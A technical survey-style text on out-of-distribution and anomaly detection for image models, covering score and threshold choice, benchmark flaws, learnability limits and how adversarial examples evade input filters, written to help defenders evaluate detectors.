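A more accurate covariance describes normal images better, but it need not improve detection. Li and colleagues started from the covariance estimated from ImageNet features and moved it step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. With each step, the Gaussian model fitted normal images less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. Likewise, in the table from Maciejewski and colleagues, plain distance beat the shared covariance on near anomalies.

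Larger encoders reduced both kinds of error but did not eliminate them. Even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best practical score did clearly worse than the oracle.

Even if these measurements are correct, they may not show a flaw peculiar to these methods. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score depends on how the anomalies are distributed. A detector trained without them will usually do worse than an oracle trained on them, even if it tests for exactly the right thing, so the gap partly measures the value of knowing the anomalies in advance. The 5 points are also an estimate of the missing information, not a strict limit, because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't.

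The DINOv3 results are the best practical reply to this critique, although Barkley and colleagues were responding to Fort. The critique is strongest for a classifier trained only to distinguish the normal classes, such as the one that confused dogs with cats. DINOv3 was not trained for such a narrow task, so its features are more likely to capture the difference between outliers and normal images. Distance from normal features is still only a proxy for whether an image is an outlier, but the AUROC of 0.97 on CIFAR-100 suggests it is often a good one. Li and colleagues themselves accept that broad pretraining generally helps.

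Balachandran responds to the critique by name and mostly supports it. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear classifier given labelled anomalies separated them from normal inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to normal data did as well. This evidence comes mainly from one family of signals, which measure how a network's features change when parts of it are switched off. Balachandran also traces one especially poor result, an AUROC of 0.326, to a mistake in the test set.

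The critique gives a defender reason not to treat a good result on one set of anomalies as evidence about another. If samples of the expected anomalies exist, as they might for a known type of product defect, using them to choose the feature directions could greatly improve detection. Without such samples, a low score means only that the image is not unusual in the features the encoder represents.

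### Which layer and which score

If the last layer discards detail, earlier layers may still contain it. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) applied the final classification step of several types of pretrained network to the output of their earlier layers and computed a confidence score at each one. A single earlier layer rarely beat the last. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped more, mainly in CLIP, whose layers differ from one another but tend to agree on the label. Averaging changed little in ordinary supervised networks.

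Their method chooses the combination of layers without using any example anomalies, by picking the one whose scores on normal images are most concentrated. For one version of CLIP, with ImageNet as normal, this lowered the average miss rate on four unfamiliar sets from 42% to 31%. Most of the gain came from textures, where the rate fell from 57% to 26%. On one set of scenes, the rate rose from 37% to 46%. This suggests that earlier layers help most with anomalies of surface and texture. The best combination also differed between normal datasets, so a defender can't copy it from someone else's system.

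The best score also depends on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on four datasets of small images. In convolutional networks (an older design that includes ResNet), the energy and largest-logit scores did best on anomalies close to the normal data, while scores based on class averages and class boundaries did best on more distant ones. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were often those that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the normal data.

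How a network is trained, as well as its architecture, affects which detector works best. According to their summary, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, and no detector was best for every training recipe.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict from the network alone which scores would work well. They measured how tightly each class's features cluster around their average, along with related properties, and used these measurements to shortlist about eight scores. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and tested it on another. Using the best score on each shortlist cut the average loss relative to the ideal choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the best fixed score. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

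Barkley and colleagues argue that the choice of score matters less as encoders improve. On the two near sets for ImageNet-200, the difference between the Mahalanobis distance and their diffusion-based score was 0.093 with the small DINOv3, 0.037 with the base and 0.005 with the large. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) compares other scores on other encoders, using 50 images per class to fit the detectors, and its results are less reassuring. These are its AUROCs for ImageNet-200 against five unfamiliar sets.

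| Encoder | MSP | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.945 | 0.829 | 0.927 |
| CLIP, base | 0.880 | 0.619 | 0.810 |
| CLIP, large | 0.928 | 0.832 | 0.861 |

The choice of score hardly matters with DINOv2, but with the base version of CLIP it determines whether the detector is useful or poor. DINOv3, though newer, does worse than DINOv2 on all three scores. A defender who upgrades the encoder therefore has to compare the scores again.

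## Setting the threshold and measuring performance

Once the defender has chosen a score, a sensible starting point for the threshold is the number of alarms the staff can check each day. Suppose a system takes in 100,000 images a day and they can check 200 alarms. If anomalies are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.2%.

### From an alarm budget to a threshold

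The defender scores $n$ normal images that played no part in fitting the detector, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th highest of these scores. A new normal image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so on average it exceeds the threshold with probability

$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 held-out images and $k=50$, this is 5.0%. The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any score in any number of dimensions. It fails for training images, as the earlier Mahalanobis distance example showed.

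A threshold set on held-out images can still miss its target false alarm rate by chance. With 1,000 images and a target of 5%, the actual rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. Stricter thresholds require more images, because about 100 held-out images must exceed the threshold to keep the typical error near a tenth of the target. That takes 2,000 images for a rate of 5%, 50,000 for 0.2% and a million for 0.01%. Even if none of 10,000 normal images triggers an alarm, the true rate could be 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million normal inputs.

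After fixing the threshold, the defender measures the detection rate separately for each kind of anomaly, because an average can hide a low rate on the hard kinds. Small samples also make these rates imprecise. A detector that catches 19 of 20 scratched products has a measured rate of 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while normal images stay the same. Suppose the scores of normal images follow a Gaussian distribution, and a new camera raises them all by half a standard deviation. A false positive rate of 5% then rises to 12.6%, and a rate of 0.1% rises to 0.48%, a larger proportional increase. The operator can watch for such shifts without labels by tracking the share of flagged inputs, which is close to the false positive rate as long as anomalies are rare. That share can also rise because anomalies have become common,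 so someone should look at a sample of the flagged images before resetting the threshold. Otherwise, the new threshold may let those anomalies through.

### When anomalies are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, and the detector catches 95% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 5%. A million inputs contain 100 anomalies, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 normal inputs, which is 49,995, so only about one alarm in 527 is a real anomaly.

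If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, this detector's AUROC is 0.99, which would look excellent in a paper. The table shows how its results on the same million inputs change as the threshold becomes stricter.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
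| 1% | 83% | 83 | 9,999 | 1 in 121 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 33 | 100 | 1 in 4 |

If a quarter of alarms must be true, the detector would therefore miss two thirds of the anomalies. AUROC obscures this because it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, and only a tiny part of that range is low enough to meet the requirement.

*On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zimek, 2016) gives a more extreme example, with 10 outliers among a million normal inputs. The detector ranks ten normal inputs first and the ten outliers right behind them, so its AUROC is 0.99999. The precision at $n$, which is the share of true outliers among the top $n$, rises from 0 at $n = 10$ to 0.5 at $n = 20$. Zimek suggests average precision as a steadier measure. It averages the precision at the rank of each outlier, which gives 0.33 in this example.

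Average precision should be compared with the share of anomalies in the test set, because a random ranking scores about that share. MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of manufactured products, has 1,258 anomalous test images and 467 normal ones, according to *MIAD* (2022), a paper that introduces another inspection dataset. A random ranking of those images would score about 0.73. If a detector had a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 98% of its alarms on that set would be true. On a production line with one defect in 10,000 items, about one in 527 of its alarms would be true, as calculated above.

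### Why no detector is good against every anomaly

A defender might hope that a better algorithm, given enough normal images, would eventually detect anomalies of every kind. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that none can without assumptions about the anomalies. They let $\alpha$ be the share of anomalies among future inputs and define the error of a detector $h$ as

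$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

With a single normal class, $R^{\text{in}}$ is the false positive rate and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the share of anomalies the detector misses. The algorithm trains only on normal data. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available detector for every $\alpha$ and every combination of normal data and anomalies under consideration.

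Detection is not learnable if normal inputs and anomalies overlap, provided that some available detectors have practically no false positives and others practically no misses. A detector that flags nothing and one that flags everything meet this condition. When $\alpha$, the proportion of anomalies, is 0, the best possible error is zero, so the algorithm's false positive rate must approach zero. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the best possible error is close to zero, so its miss rate must also approach zero. The algorithm isn't given $\alpha$, so one detector has to achieve both. This is impossible in the region of overlap because the same image could have come from either source, so any decision about it is sometimes wrong.

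*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of that paper, proves a similar result for AUROC, which depends on neither the threshold nor $\alpha$. This result applies even though an operator may find the earlier standard too strict, since nobody needs one threshold that is ideal for every share of anomalies. To see why it holds, suppose half of the normal images are of type A and half are of type B. One possible fault produces only images of type A, and another produces only images of type B. A score that ranks A as more unusual has an AUROC of 0.75 against the first fault and 0.25 against the second. Ranking B as more unusual reverses these figures, and treating both types alike gives 0.5 against each fault. The average over the two faults is 0.5 for every score, and the normal data contain no information about which fault will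 occur.

Fang and colleagues show that even without the overlap, detection remains unlearnable in general if every input is flagged by at least one available detector, there is no limit on how many inputs the detectors can accept as normal, and the detectors have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), as ordinary neural networks do. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that the result holds for detectors of any flexibility, even if the algorithm can choose how many normal examples to collect. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many distributions of normal data, and an image outside the sample can be normal under one of them and an anomaly under another.

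They also show that detection becomes possible if every anomaly lies farther than some known distance $\tau$ from all normal data. Their procedure then amounts to flagging any input more than $\tau$ from every training example. It never misses an anomaly, and its false positives disappear as the training examples fill in the normal region. When normal data and anomalies don't overlap, detection is also possible if the density of either one changes smoothly.

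The number of examples this takes depends on the dimension. Suppose normal data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of $10\tau$. Bringing 95% of the cube within $\tau$ of a training example takes at least 31 examples in 2 dimensions and more than $10^{21}$ in 20. Real images are not spread so evenly, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. A defender who relies on such properties should check that they hold for the anomalies that matter.

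### Anomalies with exactly the same scores

For any particular score, one can construct anomalies that it cannot detect at all. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves this by extending a 2021 result by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. The only condition is that different images share the same score, for some range of score values that normal images take. This is nearly always true when thousands of pixel values are reduced to one number, at least once the score is rounded.

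For each such value $t$, divide the images with score $t$ into two groups, $A_t$ and $B_t$, that both have positive probability, $a_t$ and $b_t$, among normal images with that score. Choose a positive $\epsilon_t$ smaller than both. Now define a new distribution $Q_1$ by

$$q_1(x\mid t)=\begin{cases}p(x\mid t)\,(1+\epsilon_t/a_t) & x\in A_t\\ p(x\mid t)\,(1-\epsilon_t/b_t) & x\in B_t\end{cases}$$

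and leave everything else as it was. Group $A_t$ gains probability $\epsilon_t$ and group $B_t$ loses the same amount, so each score is exactly as common as before. Swapping the signs gives a second distribution, $Q_2$. The distributions $P$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ all differ, but their scores have the same distribution. At every threshold, the detection rate therefore equals the false positive rate, and the AUROC is 0.5.

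The difference can be obvious to a person. Suppose the score is the distance from the average image, and a faulty camera returns the average image plus one fixed pattern, whose strength varies so that the distances have the same distribution as those of normal images. Anyone who saw ten of these pictures would notice the fault, but a detector that flags 5% of normal images would flag only 5% of these. The proposition does not show that such anomalies occur in practice, and $Q_1$ may differ from $P$ in a harmless way. The proposition matters most in practice when someone is deliberately looking for such anomalies.

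Jaziri and colleagues also compared the scores of different kinds of anomaly for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most anomalies scored higher than normal images, but the kinds overlapped heavily, so an operator could not tell from the score which kind had arrived. They propose computing several statistics instead of one from a diffusion model. This helps tell the kinds apart, though the same construction works against any fixed list of statistics as long as different images can have the same value for every statistic on the list.

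### Normal objects in the anomaly sets

Errors in the test data can distort a measured detection rate as much as a poor score does. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as anomalies for ImageNet. Many of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The last column of the table gives the AUROC a perfect detector would get if it scored those images like any other normal image.

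| Supposed anomalies | Images with an ImageNet object | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

Some of these errors come from the class names. Places includes hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. Others come from objects in the picture, such as the zebra in a photograph labelled "striped". The errors penalise better networks. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted its confidence as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing in the picture, which the benchmark counted as correct.

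Removing the contaminated images lowered the measured miss rates, in some cases by more than half, and changed how the scores compared. The Mahalanobis distance improved more than MSP on all four datasets that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained ImageNet objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as another manually curated set, is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. Bitterwolf's team also made simple synthetic images like those a failing camera might produce. Many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy tests, particularly some that did well on natural photographs.

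### Tuning, easy pairs and the OpenOOD results

Many detectors have adjustable settings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists several earlier papers that chose these settings using the test anomalies, including the 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score. Their published figures are too optimistic, because someone using a detector in practice doesn't know what the future anomalies will be. The OpenOOD benchmark now provides separate anomalies for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. In its first version, some classes in the outlier training data also appeared among the test anomalies, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

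Results also depend on which normal and outlier datasets are paired. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD's far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which differ from the normal photographs in both content and low-level statistics. Its near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make similarity of meaning hard to judge, Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier sets by how hard they were to detect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured similarity with CLIP features and found that the near and far labels depend on the normal data. House numbers were at a middle distance from the CIFAR sets but far from Tiny ImageNet.

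Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none performed best on every dataset. AUROC often differed greatly between near and far sets. In the more recent ImageNet-200 results described earlier, the nearest-neighbour score that Järve and colleagues tested also did much worse on the near sets than on the far ones, and even with the large DINOv3 encoder, many outliers in the near sets could still go undetected.

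The benchmark also has a harder "full-spectrum" version, which adds blurred or otherwise altered pictures of familiar objects to the normal test images. The detector should accept these, since a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues report that every current approach found this significantly challenging. This version is closer to what a defender faces after a change of camera or weather, although a defender who wants to catch camera faults would count some of these images as anomalies.

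Papers define "FPR95" differently, so readers have to check the definition when comparing results. In OpenOOD it is the share of normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies, rather than the miss rate described earlier. The two can differ considerably for the same detector.

### Industrial inspection

Detecting anomalies is much easier when inspecting manufactured products, because the camera and the product stay the same, so normal images vary little and a local defect stands out. The MVTec AD dataset covers 15 products and has 3,629 normal training images. Wizwand's *MVTec AD* page, which collects reported results, lists image-level AUROCs of 0.997 and higher. Such compilations are weak evidence for any single figure, but *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) also describes results on the older dataset as close to saturated. The best models often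 differ by less than one percentage point in AU-PRO, which measures how fully a detector marks each defective region.

The new MVTec AD 2 dataset has eight inspection tasks and more than 8,000 images. The best methods tested on it stayed below 60% average AU-PRO. The reasons fit the earlier analysis of dimensions. Some defects are extremely small and change few pixels. Some products vary a lot even without defects, which makes a defect harder to distinguish from normal variation. Other tasks involve transparent or overlapping objects, or backlighting.

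The lighting also changes between images. According to MVTec, which publishes the dataset, the test images include lighting conditions that are not necessarily in the training data. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test set private and evaluates submissions on a server, which makes it harder to tune a detector on the test anomalies.

Both datasets provide training images free of anomalies, which a factory may not have. Chen and colleagues (2026) added anomalies to the training images of MVTec LOCO, a related dataset with both logical errors and physical defects. The AUROC of ordinary methods fell significantly as the share of anomalies rose.

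### Signs that a result will not carry over

A defender reading a paper or a vendor's report should be wary in the following cases:

- The report gives an AUROC but no detection rate at a false positive rate the operation could bear. Without the scores themselves, nobody can work out one from the other.
- The number of normal test images is too small for the promised rate. A claim of 0.01% false positives based on 5,000 images rests on an expected half a false alarm.
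- The normal test images come from the same collection as the training images, with no change of camera, site or season.
- The report averages over several anomaly sets, and most of them are far from the normal data.
- Nobody has looked through the anomalies for normal objects, or the report doesn't explain how its authors chose the detector's settings.
- The encoder may have trained on the kinds of object that serve as anomalies.
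- The anomalies come from a fixed collection, but the defence has to stop people who can change their images after seeing which ones get through.

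## Testing an input filter against an attacker

A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may not hold for later ones, so a tester has to search for new images that both fool the model and pass the filter. The search must limit how much an image can change, because otherwise the attacker could submit a different picture. One common limit allows each pixel value to change by at most $e$, often 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another restricts the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

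### Many small changes add up

Suppose a model computes a linear score, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. To raise it, the attacker increases the numbers with positive weights by $e$ and decreases those with negative weights by $e$. The score then rises by

$$e\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If the weights are equal in size and their squares sum to 1, each has size $1/\sqrt d$ and the score rises by $e\sqrt d$. For $e=8/255$, the rise is 1.74 at 3,072 dimensions and 12.2 at 150,528. Random noise that changes every number by the same amount moves the score by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out.

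Whether 1.74 is a large change depends on how much the score varies between normal images. If the numbers in an image varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score's standard deviation would also be 0.25, and the attacker could move the score by about seven standard deviations. If the score measured overall brightness, and brightness had a standard deviation of 0.1 between images, the score's standard deviation would be 5.5, and the attacker could move it by only about a third of a standard deviation. The attacker's change is therefore largest, relative to normal variation, in directions where normal images hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions the most weight, so a filter that uses it could in principle detect the change.

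The filter's score is also a function of the image, so the attacker can optimize against both scores at once. Suppose the filter is linear too, with evenly spread weights unrelated to the model's. For about half of the image's numbers, the same change helps the attacker with both scores. Changing only those numbers moves each score by about 0.87, half of the maximum. The filter adds only one condition, which is easy to meet when the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers.

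Neural networks are nonlinear, but they can behave almost linearly when their input changes slightly. Carlini and Wagner point out that the fast gradient sign attack was created to demonstrate this.

### How close the nearest error lies

In 2018, two research groups argued that high dimension can make adversarial examples unavoidable for some kinds of data. Gilmer and colleagues studied points on spheres, and Shafahi and colleagues studied distributions whose density is nowhere too high. The argument is easiest to follow for the standard Gaussian.

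Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong and the filter passes. Suppose a normal input falls in $E$ with probability $p=\Phi(-a)$. A classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, says that

$$P(X\text{ lies within distance } r \text{ of } E)\ \ge\ \Phi(r-a).$$

Equality holds when $E$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other shape with the same probability has at least as many points close to it.

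| Share of normal inputs in $E$ | Half of inputs lie within | 99% of inputs lie within | First distance as a share of typical length, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 9% |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance to the nearest one. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input grows as $\sqrt d$, so the change needed to reach an error shrinks relative to the input. At 150,528 dimensions, even the larger distance, 4.8, is about 1% of the typical length. A filter helps little because the errors in $E$ are themselves normal inputs, and a filter with few false positives must pass nearly all normal inputs.

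The argument assumes data that vary in very many directions. Real images may not meet this assumption, because they vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. With 20 directions, the typical length is about 4.5, so a change of 2.3 is about half the typical length and no longer small.

A higher pixel count also does not by itself prove that a model is easier to fool. When images are enlarged by copying pixels, as in the earlier example, $e\sqrt d$ grows by the same factor as the distances between images, and a model that first averages each block of copied pixels is exactly as hard to fool as before.

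Human vision is another reason to doubt that the concentration arguments apply to photographs. Florian Tramèr notes in a paper discussed below that researchers usually presume robust classification is possible because people manage it. The concentration arguments explain how a tiny error rate can coexist with errors close to almost every input, but they don't establish that photographs are the kind of data they apply to. Nobody has measured the density of photographs well enough to settle the question.

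### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, each against up to three attackers: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows all its parameters, and one who knows only how the defender trained it and develops attacks on a copy.

Researchers have tested input filters by measuring the Euclidean distance between each original image and the adversarial example that an attack found, which shows how much the attack changed the image. A detector can be useful even if every attack succeeds, as long as it forces the attacker to make changes that people would notice.

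| Signal the detector uses | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on adversarial examples (two detectors) | MNIST: catches 98%. CIFAR-10: catches 70%, with 40% false positives | Change 10–13% larger on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Second network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: catches 81%, with 28% false positives | Change 34% larger on CIFAR-10, still invisible |
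| Minor principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier restricted to the main principal components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Catches 62% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, with about 40% false positives | Already ineffective |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Fails on both | Already ineffective |
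| Density of learned features | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Change 86% larger on MNIST |
| Disagreement when random parts of the network are switched off (dropout) | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Change 80% larger on MNIST, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Removes 80% of weak attacks | No larger change needed |

Several detectors had looked effective because their designers tested them on weak attacks. The network that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not tailored to the detector, the network caught 81% of examples and flagged over a quarter of normal images.

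The principal-component detector had found a real difference that was specific to MNIST. The border pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always black, so they hardly vary across normal images, while typical adversarial examples put faint grey in the border. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

The density detector assumes that adversarial examples lie in low-density regions of feature space. On CIFAR-10, 80% of them had a higher density than the images they came from. This detector resembles the nearest-neighbour score described earlier, so good results on unfamiliar objects are not evidence that such a score will stop an attacker.

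The dropout detector did best. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge of it failed because it still caught 60% of the images. They found that the attack's mathematical objective guided the search poorly, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have thought dropout much safer than it was. Carlini and Wagner still did not consider it completely broken, because the changes on MNIST were close to visible, though those on CIFAR-10 remained imperceptible.

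Hiding the parameters gave little protection. For one of the detectors trained on adversarial examples, the attacker trained their own copy on a separate half of the training data. Attacks prepared on this copy worked 98% of the time against the original, with changes only 4% larger than against an undefended model in the same situation.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. They tested ten early detectors on small images, so their results can't rule out a better detector. The results do show that a high detection rate is weak evidence of security if the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector.

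### What a robust detector would imply

Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution, proving that a detector robust to changes of size $e$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $e/2$.

Here a detector means the model and its filter together, which either label an image or reject it. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $e$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $e$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$, at most $e/2$ from $x$, and does the following:

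1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

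$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac e2+\tfrac e2=e.$$

The detector is robust throughout that region, so any image it accepts there gets the correct label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because it has to search for an accepted image within $e/2$ of its input. With $e=8/255$, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values in that range, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ candidate images. A search that avoids checking them all would have to solve an optimisation problem over a neural network, with no guarantee of finding an accepted image.

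Even so, Tramèr argues that such a classifier would be surprising. A lack of training data seems to be what limits robust classifiers, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can already produce a network that resists attack on all of its training images, but it is only partly robust on new ones. More computing power has not closed that gap, though nobody has proved that it can't.

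This gives a quick plausibility test. From a detector's published error rates, Tramèr computes a lower bound on the robust accuracy it claims,

$$1-(\text{false positive rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{ordinary classification error}),$$

and compares it with the best robust classifier at half the distance. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claim exceeded what the best classifiers then achieved.

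| Detector, data | Limit $e$ | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at $e/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per number | 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 66% | 79% |

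The detector by Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score. Some of the 12 exceeded the benchmark only narrowly, and the comparison cannot prove any of them wrong. But most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke many of them. Raghuram and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they reported good detection at a Euclidean limit of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Within that limit, an attacker can often submit a genuine digit of another class, so their attack must have missed easy solutions.

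The reduction does not show that robust detection is impossible. A detector can cover twice the distance that the matching classifier can, and a fast robust detector might exist even if the only matching classifier is too slow to use. The proof also requires a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjoining pixels they cover, does not obey it. Because the proof concerns the worst possible change within the limit, it does not show how well a detector can work against attackers who cannot find that change.

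### Where detection still helps

Many attackers don't know that a filter exists or don't bother to study it. A good detector can be very effective against them until they have a reason to adapt. A detector based on dropout caught 95% of such attacks on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and newer detectors do better.

Keeping a detector's design secret can help against attackers who do adapt, but how much varies. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, attacked seven detectors with full knowledge of each. AUROC fell to 0.00 for five of them and to 0.05 or less for the other two, so nearly every attacked image looked more authentic than nearly every real one. The same images often failed against other detectors. Attacks transferred mostly between similar networks, and every attack prepared on a single detector left at least one of the others almost unaffected.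 A detector that differs from the public ones may therefore be harder to fool, provided attackers can't guess its design.

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to determine whether each pixel value is rounded up or down to a prime number. They then check whether an image's neighbours in this rounded space agree with its neighbours in feature space. They report strong detection, including against adaptive attackers. But the key makes the rounding unpredictable, so the defender has to protect it like a password and replace it if it leaks.

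An attacker without a good copy of the system can still learn from its responses, so limiting the number of attempts helps. Some query-based attacks need tens of thousands of nearly identical images, and a defender can detect this pattern by monitoring the sequence of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that two standard attacks of this kind never succeeded against its detector. In one setting, the same attacks beat an older detector, Blacklight, 35% and 55% of the time. An adaptive attack called OARS got past the new detector, but only by adding a lot of visible noise, according to the researchers.

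Repeated attempts improve an attacker's chance of success even when the attacker learns nothing from each one. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each variant, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 20 variants gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Practising on a similar system elsewhere has the same effect and leaves no trace in the defender's logs.

Certified detection is the only protection here that does not depend on what the attacker knows. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can produce an accepted wrong label for a particular image. Tramèr reports that Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified 37% of CIFAR-10 images at $e=8/255$ and 32% at 16/255. The best certified classifier in the comparison reached 39% and 33% at half those distances, almost exactly as expected from the reduction. The remaining images, nearly two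 thirds of the total at 8/255, have no guarantee, and a certificate for changes of 8/255 does not cover a sticker or a rotated image.

### Recent tests with adaptive attacks

Detectors for vision-language models, which process pictures together with text, clearly show the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares an image with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, which a small network trained on normal and adversarial images turns into a score. With one version of CLIP on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was about 0.99 for each of five known attacks. When the detector was trained on only one of the attacks, its AUROC on the other four was still 0.90 to 0.98.

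They then generated attacks separately against each detector, taking its score into account. The table gives the average AUROC over three types of attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Density of features | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The new detector still performed best but lost most of its apparent reliability. The feature distances, which did well on unfamiliar objects in earlier sections, were closer to chance than to perfect detection here. The paper describes its adaptive attack only briefly, so a more determined attacker might lower all of these figures.

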